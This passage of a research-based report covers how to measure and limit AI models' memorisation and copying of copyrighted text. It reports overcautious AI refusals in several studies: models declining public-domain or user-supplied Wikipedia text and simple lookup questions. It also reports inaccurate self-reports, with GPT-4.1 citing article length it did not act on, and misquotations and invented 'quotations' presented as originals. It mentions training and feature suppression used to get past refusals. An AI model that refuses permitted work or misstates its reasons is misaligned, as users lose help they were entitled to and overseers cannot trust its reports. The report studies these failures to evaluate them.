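Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate was about 0.6% for passages drawn at random from Books3. But its coverage was effectively complete for George Orwell's *1984*, about 96% for the first *Harry Potter* book, about 49% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and under 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*. Copyright claims concern particular books, and an average rate is therefore poor evidence about any one of them.

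Coverage also depends heavily on how reliably a model must copy a passage for it to count. The table gives the figures for the first *Harry Potter* book in three models, all trained on Books3.

| Model | Coverage at p of 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

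The two Llama models are about the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Within each size class, newer Llama versions generally memorised more of a given book than older ones. Models from other developers memorised much less, even when they had probably seen the text. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B.

Longer prefixes can reveal much more memorized text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Coverage therefore depends on the procedure as well as the model, and the figures here are lower bounds on how much the model has memorized. They also don't represent Books3 as a whole, because the researchers picked only half of their 200 books at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones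 and works by authors suing Meta.

This test is impractical for pirating a book, because the tester has to supply half the text to get the other half. *Harry Potter* is the exception. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of the first line, Llama 3.1 70B generated the 304-page book with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers only had to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped.

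### Copies with small differences

An exact-match test can miss a reproduced passage because of a single space. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which two versions differ only in the spacing around a dash. Llama 2 70B had less than a 0.1% chance of producing the passage exactly, but about a 78% chance of producing it with the spacing changed.

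To allow for small differences, a tester needs to measure the distance between two texts. Hamming distance counts the positions at which they differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For the light edit of the bridge sentence, both are 3. But if the copy began "The old Harrow Bridge" and was otherwise exact, every later word would shift by one place. The Hamming distance over the first 25 words would be 24, while the Levenshtein distance would be 1.

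The risk is the combined probability of every version within the chosen distance of the passage, and there are far too many versions to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two places. Sampling avoids having to check them all, but reliably estimating a 0.1% risk takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

The researchers used beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once. At each step, their method extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with the model's 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the best 20. After the last step, it returns up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities. The researchers add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true text. The sum may be too low, because the search can discard a close variant, but it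 can't be too high. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

The search works because a probable passage consists mostly of tokens that the model ranks as most likely. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would bring the continuation's probability below 0.1%. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% therefore contains at most nine such tokens.

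Greedy decoding exactly reproduced 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. Allowing five edits raised this to 1.62%. Using probabilities but still requiring an exact match gave 1.42%, and using probabilities with five edits allowed gave 2.57%, more than four times the 0.61% from greedy decoding. For *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages passed the threshold only when near-verbatim versions counted, and 1,289 of them had no chance of being reproduced exactly. Five edits in 50 tokens is still a narrow allowance. The light edit, which changed three words in 25, would exceed it if the changes continued at the same rate.

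### What a model would produce by chance

A match with a work's text doesn't prove that the model memorised that work. Microsoft hadn't trained Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but in the book study by Cooper and colleagues, the model reproduced four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which presumably appeared elsewhere in the training data.

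Short matches can occur without memorisation, because a capable model can often guess the next few words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from articles that appeared after the training cutoff. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which is the false-positive rate. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the newer passages turned out to be text the model had already seen.

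The researchers turn this comparison into a formal test. They rank the 5,000 new passages by the probability the model assigns to the correct continuation. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a suspect passage has to score higher than the fifth-highest new passage. If the suspect passage were also new to the model, it would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so it would pass by chance at most five times in 5,001. After subtracting the false positives, the researchers count 2.64% of the 50-token continuations as memorised, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token ones, even though the raw rate of exact matches was ten times as high for the 10-token continuations.

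The guarantee holds only if the new passages closely resemble the suspect ones, and some works have no close match. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones. For living authors, Cooper and colleagues paired each book in Llama's training data with a later book by the same author as a control. They paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the later book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe, which would have been in the training data. A single control book isn't a random sample, so this comparison has no certified error rate.

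In each of the four pairs, the control book's most predictable passage had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Any passage more probable than its pair's control passage counted as memorised, a far lower threshold than the earlier study's 0.1%. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 31.3% of the Coates book, just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and as much as 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but effectively none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

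Much of that text would never appear in an answer. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% confidence, which at a thousand attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if it clears the chance baseline and the model can produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* is 12.3%, or 18.7% if near-verbatim versions count. A plaintiff who argues that the weights contain a copy would cite the 68.5%, but the smaller figures are the relevant ones for claims about what users can obtain.

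### Scores for a whole book

Testers of a commercial assistant can usually see only the text of its answers, so researchers compare long outputs with the original book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a measure called near-verbatim recall. They find the longest run of words that the output shares with the book, then repeat the search on either side of it. They merge runs separated by no more than two words and discard any shorter than 20 words. They then merge runs across gaps of up to ten words and discard any shorter than 100. The score is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book. For the first *Harry Potter* book, scores ranged from 4% to 96% across four commercial models.

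Near-verbatim recall is a strict form of accumulated common substrings. It doesn't count the words inside the gaps, and it can miss passages that the model reproduces out of order. The 100-word minimum is meant to exclude chance matches, since a model is extremely unlikely to produce that much of a book's exact wording without having memorised it. The minimum also makes the score useless for texts shorter than 100 words. The bridge paragraph has 56 words, so a perfect recitation would score zero.

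*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called book memorisation coverage, which has a much lower minimum match length. The researchers gave a model a plot summary of each excerpt in a book, collected 100 answers per summary and compared every answer with the entire book. The score is the percentage of the book's words that fall in at least one run of five or more words shared with an answer. Phrases that already appeared in the summary don't count, because the model could have copied them from the prompt.

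Unrelated texts share five-word runs often enough that this score means little without a baseline. Liu and colleagues found an average score of 0.90% when they compared 30 books with unrelated books. The average was 11.10% when they compared the 30 books with answers that a model had written for unrelated books, presumably because so many answers produce more chance matches.

Ordinary GPT-4o averaged 7.36% across 81 books, with no shared run longer than 26 words. That average is below the 11.10% measured when there was nothing to memorise, although the comparison is loose because the 11.10% came from models with extra training on novels. Even when those models did reproduce books from memory, between 77% and 90% of the words counted were in runs of only five to nine words. The score should therefore always be reported with the longest shared run.

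### Copying in ordinary use

The tests described so far deliberately try to draw text out of a model, which most people who use an assistant are not trying to do. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad measurement of what these users receive. Its results are now dated, since it covered models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. The researchers gave the models 3,696 everyday writing prompts, such as a request for a travel post about Rwanda, and searched ten terabytes of web text for passages of at least 50 characters that matched the responses.

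Such matches made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. The median for people on comparable tasks was zero. Explanatory writing contained at least three times as much matching text as creative writing, and encyclopedia-style articles averaged over 27%. When the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before their training cutoff as for later ones, which suggests that it came partly from memorisation and not only from common phrases.

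These percentages don't measure infringement, because a 50-character match can be a stock phrase like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", and much of the web text was free for anyone to reuse. Long matches are better evidence of memorisation, but they were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Most of the longest matches involved code, though Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes.

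Aerni and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt would reduce the overlap. Anthropic's general instructions for Claude reduced it slightly. Instructions written specifically to discourage copying worked better, lowering the overlap from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. But the models still occasionally produced matches of 600 to 700 characters, which a developer looking only at the average would miss.

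Aerni and colleagues could only guess at what the models had trained on. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, chose three models with fully public training data and searched all of it for matches. Prompting with 50-token prefixes from training documents produced 4 to 57 times as much copying as prompting with ordinary sentences, measured by a version of near-verbatim recall. With ordinary sentences, at most 0.03% of outputs were complete matches of 50 tokens or more.

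In three of the four combinations of model and training data, output generated without a prompt contained about as much copied text as output generated from the prefixes, or more. Most of the copied text in the unprompted output was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data.

Barmina and colleagues compare the two kinds of copying by dividing the score without deliberate extraction by the sum of that score and the score with prefixes. A ratio of 0.5 means the two scores are equal. OLMo 3 32B scored 0.025 with no prompt and 0.009 with prefixes, which gives a ratio of about 0.74. With ordinary sentences, the score was 4 to 57 times lower than with prefixes, which gives a ratio between about 0.02 and 0.2. A low ratio doesn't mean a model has memorised little, so the researchers also report the underlying scores. The three models had no training as assistants, so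 the results may not reflect what a chatbot's users would see.

*Mimir* (2026), a report on a model with fewer than two billion parameters, applies the same method. The developers found only two matches of 50 tokens or more across 1,000 ordinary prompts in English and Danish. When they prompted the model with 2,000 prefixes from training documents, they found matches of that length in 847 documents, many of them code, formulas or strings of numbers. They report the 847 as a share of the 141 million documents in the training data, or about 0.0006%. That share would be tiny for almost any model, because 2,000 prompts can reach only a small part of a collection that large. The share of prompts that produced a long match would be more informative.

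## Testing whether facts, meaning and permitted quotations survive

An answer about a protected text can fail by staying too close to the source's wording, misstating its content, or refusing something the rule permits. The copying scores in the previous section detect only the first failure. Gibberish and refusals share no long runs of words with the source, so they score as well as a good summary.

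Reducing one kind of failure can easily increase another. A model that avoids the source's words may replace a precise word with an inaccurate one, and a model that declines whenever it might be copying will also decline harmless requests. A developer therefore needs a separate test for each failure. The test for closeness to the source has to cover copied plots and characters as well as wording.

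### Copied events and characters

In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) built an automatic test of non-literal copying. They took plot summaries of 118 novels still under copyright from CliffsNotes study guides and had GPT-4 list about twenty main events from each summary. They then gave a model the beginning of a story based on one of these events and asked it to write an original story. A smaller language model checked the result for each listed event, and a program searched it for the names of the novel's characters, ignoring any that were in the prompt. A story counted as copying if it contained more than five of the events or more than three of the characters.

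The benchmark also has a test of literal copying, in which the model continues passages from 16 novels. A fact recall test asks 589 short questions about the same books. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 3 70B and three ways of reducing its copying. The fact recall score, out of 100, measures how closely the words of the model's answers match those of the correct answers.

| Version of Llama 3 70B | Literal copying | Copied events | Copied characters | Fact recall |
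|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| With a system prompt against copying | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 39.9 |
| With copied runs of words blocked during decoding | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |

Blocking copied runs of text almost eliminated literal copying but had no real effect on the copying of plots and characters, so measuring only wording would have made the method look successful. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, reduced all three kinds of copying, but the model also lost a quarter of its fact recall. We can't tell why from the score, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score close to zero.

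GPT-4 Turbo copied wording less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.4% against 2.0%) but copied plot events more often (3.4% against 1.5%). These models are now old, so the rates are less useful than the finding that one kind of copying doesn't predict the other.

To check the automatic scores, Chen and colleagues had people look for the listed events and characters in a sample of the stories. The name search closely matched their findings. The event checker caught 87% of the events that people found, but the annotators judged that about a third of the events it reported weren't there. Errors of that size could easily push a story over the limit of five, so a person should read any story that the checker flags. The name search can miss a story that copies a character's whole life but changes the name.

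The annotators decided only whether an event or character appeared in the story, which is a much simpler question than whether the story infringes. The researchers say nobody should draw legal conclusions from the scores.

### Similar meaning and similar style

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing embeddings can match a reworded copy to its source without relying on shared words, but a good summary also means much the same as its source. The close paraphrase of the bridge story and the acceptable summary should both score high, so no threshold on meaning alone can reliably tell them apart. Embeddings are also a poor check on accuracy, because changing 14,000 drivers to 40,000 preserves the topic and nearly all of the meaning. When Chen and colleagues tried an embedding-based score on their literal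 test, it tracked ROUGE-L so closely that they reported only ROUGE-L.

It helps to compare plot, characters and style separately. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, cite an earlier tool, AIStorySimilarity, whose plot and character scores correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.85. Their framework, PSALM, tries to follow EU copyright law more directly. Six of its evaluators compare two texts for writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes and the invented world. Four others check whether a resemblance might be lawful because it is parody, pastiche, quotation or a stock element common to the genre. Each evaluator divides its topic into narrower questions, has a language model (GPT-5-nano) answer them on a five-level scale, and combines the answers into a score between 0 and 1.

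Scharrenberg and Sun tested the evaluators on 50 pairs of texts they had written to represent known levels of similarity. Every evaluator came within 0.1 of the intended score at least 92% of the time. The only large errors were on characters and pastiche, where human experts also disagree. This shows that the judge model applies the researchers' instructions consistently, but not that a copyright lawyer or a court would agree with its scores, since neither took part and the researchers chose the weights by their own reading of the law. Lawyers generally regard an author's style, as distinct from the text itself, as free to imitate, so a high style score alone is weak evidence of infringement.

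In the main experiment, Scharrenberg and Sun trained a small Llama model on passages from old Dutch literature, in English and modern Dutch translation. Style and plot scores rose to nearly 1, but so did the exact-match scores. A recited passage naturally has the style of the original, so the style score does little to measure style separately from wording.

After the researchers used unlearning on some of the works, exact copies of them disappeared, while style scores settled at about 0.25 to 0.35. The English model had averaged 0.18 before it saw any of the passages, so a modest resemblance remained.

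### Checking the facts one by one

The simplest test of fidelity is to ask questions based on the source. A developer can put them to the model directly to test what it knows, as Wei and colleagues' benchmark, CoTaEval, does for news articles. Alternatively, the developer can have a second reader, human or machine, answer them using only the assistant's summary. This tests whether the summary gives the user the facts, and it penalises omissions as well as errors.

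Claim-by-claim checking starts from the answer instead. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked every statement against a trusted source. The score is

supported statements ÷ all statements

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) measures the percentage of a text's individual factual claims that a trusted source supports. On biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%. An automatic version produced estimates that differed from the human scores by less than two percentage points. To check a paraphrase, the developer uses the original text as the trusted source.

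Suppose an assistant gives this account of the bridge story:

> Harrow Bridge has been closed since Tuesday evening because of a cracked pylon. About 40,000 drivers a day are using the back roads, and the work will last until March.

Its longest shared run with the article is three words ("the back roads"), so it passes any reasonable copying test. The claims fare worse.

| Claim in the answer | What the article says | Supported? |
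|---|---|---|
| The bridge has been closed since Tuesday evening | It shut at dusk on Tuesday | Yes |
| A cracked pylon is the reason | It shut after a crew found the crack | Yes |
| 40,000 drivers a day are affected | 14,000 drivers cross it every day | No |
| Drivers are on the back roads | They had learned the back roads | Yes |
| The work will run until March | The county engineer expects repairs to last until March | No |

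The answer scores three out of five, or 60%. The last claim is unsupported because the article gives a named engineer's forecast, which the answer presents as a certainty. A careless checker would accept the claim because the month is right, and report 80%. Words such as "expects", "alleged" and "up to" are easy to lose in a paraphrase, so the checker should have an explicit instruction to mark a claim as unsupported if its qualifier is missing.

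The score also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. "Harrow Bridge is closed" would get 100%, although it omits the cause, the number of drivers and the likely reopening date. Evaluations should therefore use both claim-checking to find errors and question answering to find omissions.

A cheaper method is to give a judge model both texts and ask for a single mark for faithfulness. This can catch an answer that misleads even though each statement in it is accurate, such as one that puts two true events in an order that implies one caused the other. But a single mark doesn't show which fact is wrong, and judges differ in how much inference they allow. The acceptable summary in the first section mentions a "22-mile detour", which a strict judge would reject because the article says only that there are 22 miles of back roads. The developer has to decide whether to allow such inferences,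 then compare the judge's marks with people's marks on a sample of answers.

### How accurately assistants report the news

One of the largest tests of fidelity is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

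They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as a citation that didn't support the claim, were the most common, at 31% of answers. Gemini had them in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant exceeded 24%. Accuracy is a closer measure of whether facts survive, and 20% of answers had a significant error of fact or quotation. The four assistants were nearly equal on accuracy, with such errors in 18% to 22% of their answers.

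Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often, to 20% for Gemini. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000. In the BBC article it cited, Graham had said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity's wording would be acceptable as a paraphrase, but the quotation marks present it as Graham's own.

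Misquotation is a particular risk when a developer discourages copying, because a model that has learned to reword its sources might also reword their quotations. An n-gram check or ROUGE-L used to penalize copying would give the reworded quotation a better score. A developer can catch this by comparing everything inside quotation marks with the source word for word and counting any difference as an error.

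Other errors came from small substitutions that changed the meaning even when most of the words were right. ChatGPT reported that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". Gemini said that a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them.

The study doesn't show that copyright safeguards caused any of this. Many errors came from outdated information. For example, three of the assistants still named Francis as pope after his death. The broadcasters also have a stake in the subject, though their journalists were well placed to recognise distortions of their own reports.

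Comparing only the BBC's answers suggests some improvement. The share with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% in its first round, collected in December 2024, to 37%, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotes from BBC articles in that first round were altered or missing from the article. That is a share of quotes, while the later 12% is a share of answers that contain quotes, so the two figures aren't comparable.

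In October 2025 the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October figures. Those figures come from tests of assistants that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are a weak guide to the assistants of late 2026.

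The assistants refused only 17 of the broadcasters' 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. That isn't entirely good news. NewsGuard, a monitoring company cited by BBC/EBU, found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025, and saw this as one cause of an increase in false answers. Still, the toolkit BBC/EBU published alongside the study lists refusing a legitimate news question as an error.

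### Needless refusals

Requests for exact text produce many more refusals than news questions do. In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) tested whether models distinguish copyrighted books from those in the public domain. They asked seven models for long passages from 20 popular books of each kind, with prompts such as a request for the full first chapter. They counted matches of more than 160 characters as substantial copying, a limit borrowed from the German statute on upload platforms.

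Their main measure is the ratio of protected text to public-domain text that a model reproduced. A low ratio should mean that the model recites public-domain text freely but limits how much protected text it reproduces. The researchers also labelled a sample of the responses by hand. The table shows the ratio and some of those labels for four of the models.

| Model | Ratio of protected to public-domain text | Protected books: long match | Protected books: made-up text presented as the original | Public-domain books: refusal |
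|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.023 | 7.3% | 3.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.023 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 91.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.367 | 8.8% | 30.7% | 11.5% |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.022 | 0.5% | 61.9% | 0.0% |

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca behaved very differently, but a developer who looked only at the ratio would rate them as equally good because their ratios are nearly the same. GPT-4 reproduced public-domain books at length and withheld most protected text. GPT-3.5 refused nearly everything. Alpaca, a much smaller model, refused nothing and made up most of its "quotations".

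OpenAI's updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lowered the ratio of protected to public-domain text that each model recited to about 0.02. The ratio had been 0.114 for GPT-3.5 and 0.143 for GPT-4. Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the average amount of protected text fell from 2,895 characters per book to 62, but the model also lost most of its public-domain text, which fell from about 25,000 characters to 2,700. GPT-4's protected text fell from 3,324 characters to 775, while its public-domain text rose from about 23,000 to 33,000.

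The percentages may overstate the harm from apparent over-refusal, because the main labels counted a response as a refusal even if it also contained a summary. In a smaller sample where a response could have several labels, about 10.5% of responses to requests for protected books combined the two, which is roughly what a good rule would require. Mueller and colleagues didn't check whether the summaries were correct. They also classified the books by European copyright terms, which differ from American ones, so anyone running a test of this kind has to state which country's law they are applying.

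Needless copyright refusals continued after these results from late 2023. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek the text of 3,121 Wikipedia articles and asked the models to repeat it. Counting refusals for any reason, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Some of the GPT refusals cited copyright, although the user had supplied the text and Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to reproduce its articles with attribution.

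The reason a model gives for refusing is also unreliable evidence of why it refused. GPT-4.1 most often cited the article's length, but the researchers counted more than 380 instances in which it repeated an article longer than one it had called too long. The models also didn't always refuse openly. Some responses began to repeat the text and stopped partway, or offered a summary instead. A test that only searches for phrases like "I can't" would miss these responses.

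A single attempt can also mislead. GPT-4.1 had not previously refused to repeat an article on anti-abortion movements, but it refused in 75 of 100 further attempts.

### A minimal test set

A small test can cover all three failures if it includes some requests the assistant should fulfil and some it should decline. The set below follows the rule proposed earlier, which allows quoting up to two sentences from a work. The numbers are a starting point for a developer with limited time.

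| Request | Material | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| "What did this article report?" | 40 protected news articles | The main facts, with their qualifiers, in new words and a new order |
| "Quote the sentence about …" | The same 40 articles | The exact sentence, with credit |
| "Give me the full text" | 20 protected articles and 20 songs | No long passage, and an offer of a summary |
| "Write an original story that begins …" | 20 protected novels | Few of the novel's events or characters |
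| "Recite …" | 20 public-domain poems | The complete text, without errors |
| "Correct the spelling in this" | 20 pasted texts, half of them protected | The whole text, with only the mistakes changed |

The quotation requests should have their own row because a safeguard can damage quotation without affecting summaries. ParaPO, a training method described in the next section, made models worse at recalling famous quotations. A developer should run the article requests both with and without the article in the prompt. If the assistant gets a fact wrong when the article is in the prompt, it has distorted the source, but without the article it may never have known the fact. Running all the requests on the model from before the safeguard was added shows which errors the safeguard introduced.

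Every response then gets three marks. For closeness, the developer records the longest run of text shared with the source and the total length of all shared runs. For fiction, the developer also records copied events and characters. These closeness scores apply only where the source is protected and the user hasn't supplied it for editing. For fidelity, a checker lists unsupported claims, missing main facts and altered quotations. For refusal, a person or a judge model decides whether the response did what the user asked, regardless of its wording. Two people should mark a sample of the responses independently, so that the developer can report how often they agree with each other and with the automatic scores.

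The over-refusal rate should be a share of all permitted requests, while the rates of unfaithful and too-close answers should be shares of the answers given. Suppose an assistant receives 200 permitted requests about protected texts and refuses 40 of them. Of its 160 answers, 24 are unfaithful and another 8 are too close to the source. The over-refusal rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%. The unfaithful rate is 24 out of 160, or 15%, and the too-close rate is 8 out of 160, or 5%. Dividing the 24 unfaithful answers by all 200 requests would give 12%, and refusing more requests would lower that figure further.

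The developer can also report the share of permitted requests that the assistant handled acceptably, here 128 of 200 (64%), but only alongside the other three figures. An assistant that refused nothing but misreported the source 72 times would also score 64%, and it would be much worse for anyone relying on it for news. Requests that the assistant should decline need a separate line showing the share of responses that contained a long protected passage.

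Testers should run each request about ten times, since answers vary, but they also need many different requests. If 300 independent requests produce no long copied passages, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Running the same 30 requests ten times gives less assurance, because those 30 may not include a song the model has memorized.

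## Training the model to paraphrase or refuse

A developer can further train a model that recites too much, either to decline requests for long protected passages (refusal tuning) or to favour a reworded passage over the memorised original (paraphrase preference training).

### How refusal tuning works

The simplest method is to train the model on example dialogues. The developer writes requests with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, as it learned to predict ordinary text. One example might pair a request for the full text of an article about a bridge closure with an answer that declines to reproduce it but gives the closure, the detour and the engineer's forecast. The examples must also include permitted requests with full answers, such as a recitation of Keats. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse any request for a poem.

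A preference pair contains two answers to the same request, and training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. When the chosen answer is a summary, rejecting a recitation teaches the model not to recite, and rejecting a bare refusal teaches it to offer help. The lyrics example in OpenAI's Model Spec looks much like such a pair, because it labels an answer that offers an analysis as compliant and one that begins with the first verse as a violation.

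In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer has to value a summary above a bare refusal. A formula from Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won’t*, shows how this could work, although they use it to evaluate answers and not to train on them:

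score = α × helpfulness − β × risk of infringement

Helpfulness and risk both run from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses the weights α and β. If both weights are 1, a recitation with helpfulness 0.9 and risk 0.9 scores 0, a bare refusal with helpfulness 0.1 and risk 0 scores 0.1, and a summary with helpfulness 0.7 and risk 0.1 scores 0.6. If the developer raises β to 7, the summary's score drops to 0 and the bare refusal scores highest. A developer who sets β too high out of concern about lawsuits can therefore unintentionally train a model to refuse everything.

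### A worked case with lawyers

Sharma and colleagues built a training set with ten intellectual property lawyers. They defined nine kinds of risky request, including verbatim excerpts, translations, detailed summaries, fan fiction and copies of software, and used OpenAI's models to generate 9,000 prompts. They first trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on about 250 American fair use cases. The trained model and the original Qwen each answered every prompt. The lawyers reviewed the pairs of answers to choose the preferred one, and the researchers used these choices for further training.

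When a user asked for the first 100 words of *Harry Potter* for school, the ordinary Llama 3 began reciting. The tuned version declined and offered to help the user study the book. Tuning Llama 3.1 8B cut its average longest match with protected text from 7.2 to 3.3, while only adding an instruction to the prompt cut it to 5.6. Tuning also raised the model's combined 0-to-1 score for helpfulness and legal safety from 0.04 to 0.76. With the instruction alone, the score was 0.03.

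The table that gives these figures probably contains a typing error, because one helpfulness-minus-risk score is 5.26 and all the others are below 0.5. The matches were already short before training, which suggests that the large rise in the combined score came mostly from how the scorers judged fan fiction, translations and similar text. The test prompts came from the same nine categories as the training prompts, so the scores don't show how the model treats a request for a public-domain poem.

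The model also learns its trainers' view of the law. In one example, a user asks how to reverse-engineer the algorithms of a commercial data program and requests sample code. The tuned model warns that this would likely infringe copyright, then supplies original code based on general techniques. The code is useful, but the warning is too broad, because copyright doesn't protect an algorithm as an idea. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limit on copyright in their own description of the category.

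Using the tuned model for only a minority of conversations partly avoids over-refusal. One program flags prompts that may involve protected works, another searches the web to check each work's copyright status, and only prompts about works confirmed to be protected go to the tuned model. This adds delay and requires the developer to run two models.

### A response to the request, not a loss of the text

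Refusal tuning mainly teaches a model to recognise a kind of request. Training on a dialogue that ends in "I can't provide the full lyrics" doesn't necessarily make the model less likely to produce the lyrics in other settings. A user who asks in an unusual way may therefore still get them, and researchers have used further training to make assistants reproduce memorised book text that they normally withhold.

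In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with that of a smaller DeepSeek model, looking for patterns that only one of them had. They found one in the OpenAI model that governed copyright refusals and seems to be separate from paraphrasing. When they amplified it, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they suppressed it, the model attempted requests it would otherwise have declined.

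But the model usually made up the text instead of reciting it correctly, and its writing became much less coherent. The experiment therefore shows that a model can have a mechanism for refusing that is separate from its ability to recall a text. It is unclear whether this model had ever memorised the works it refused to recite, because the intervention may have damaged its recall. The researchers make no claim about whether OpenAI trained the behaviour deliberately.

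A model that refuses requests because of how they look will sometimes refuse harmless ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own certainty, included word-lookup questions that only required choosing among four possible answers, not reproducing a long passage. Most of the refusals in the test were still on these questions. They came mainly from OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and most cited copyright. Anthropic's models and the newer Gemini 3 models almost never refused, so the problem isn't inevitable.

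### What developers disclose

Companies publish much less about how they train commercial models to handle copyright than about how they want those models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec's lyrics example therefore shows how OpenAI wants its models to respond, but not how many similar examples were used in training or how well the training worked.

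In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. These results are too broad to show how often the models decline a permitted quotation. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic didn't disclose the two models' training data or methods.

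System prompts are easier to inspect than training. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a documentation page dated September 1, gives the instructions for the Claude website and mobile apps. They bar Claude from reproducing lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles "in whole or in part". The ban covers a chorus, a song's last lines, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. After declining once, Claude should keep declining if the request is narrowed or reworded, and offer to describe or analyse the work.

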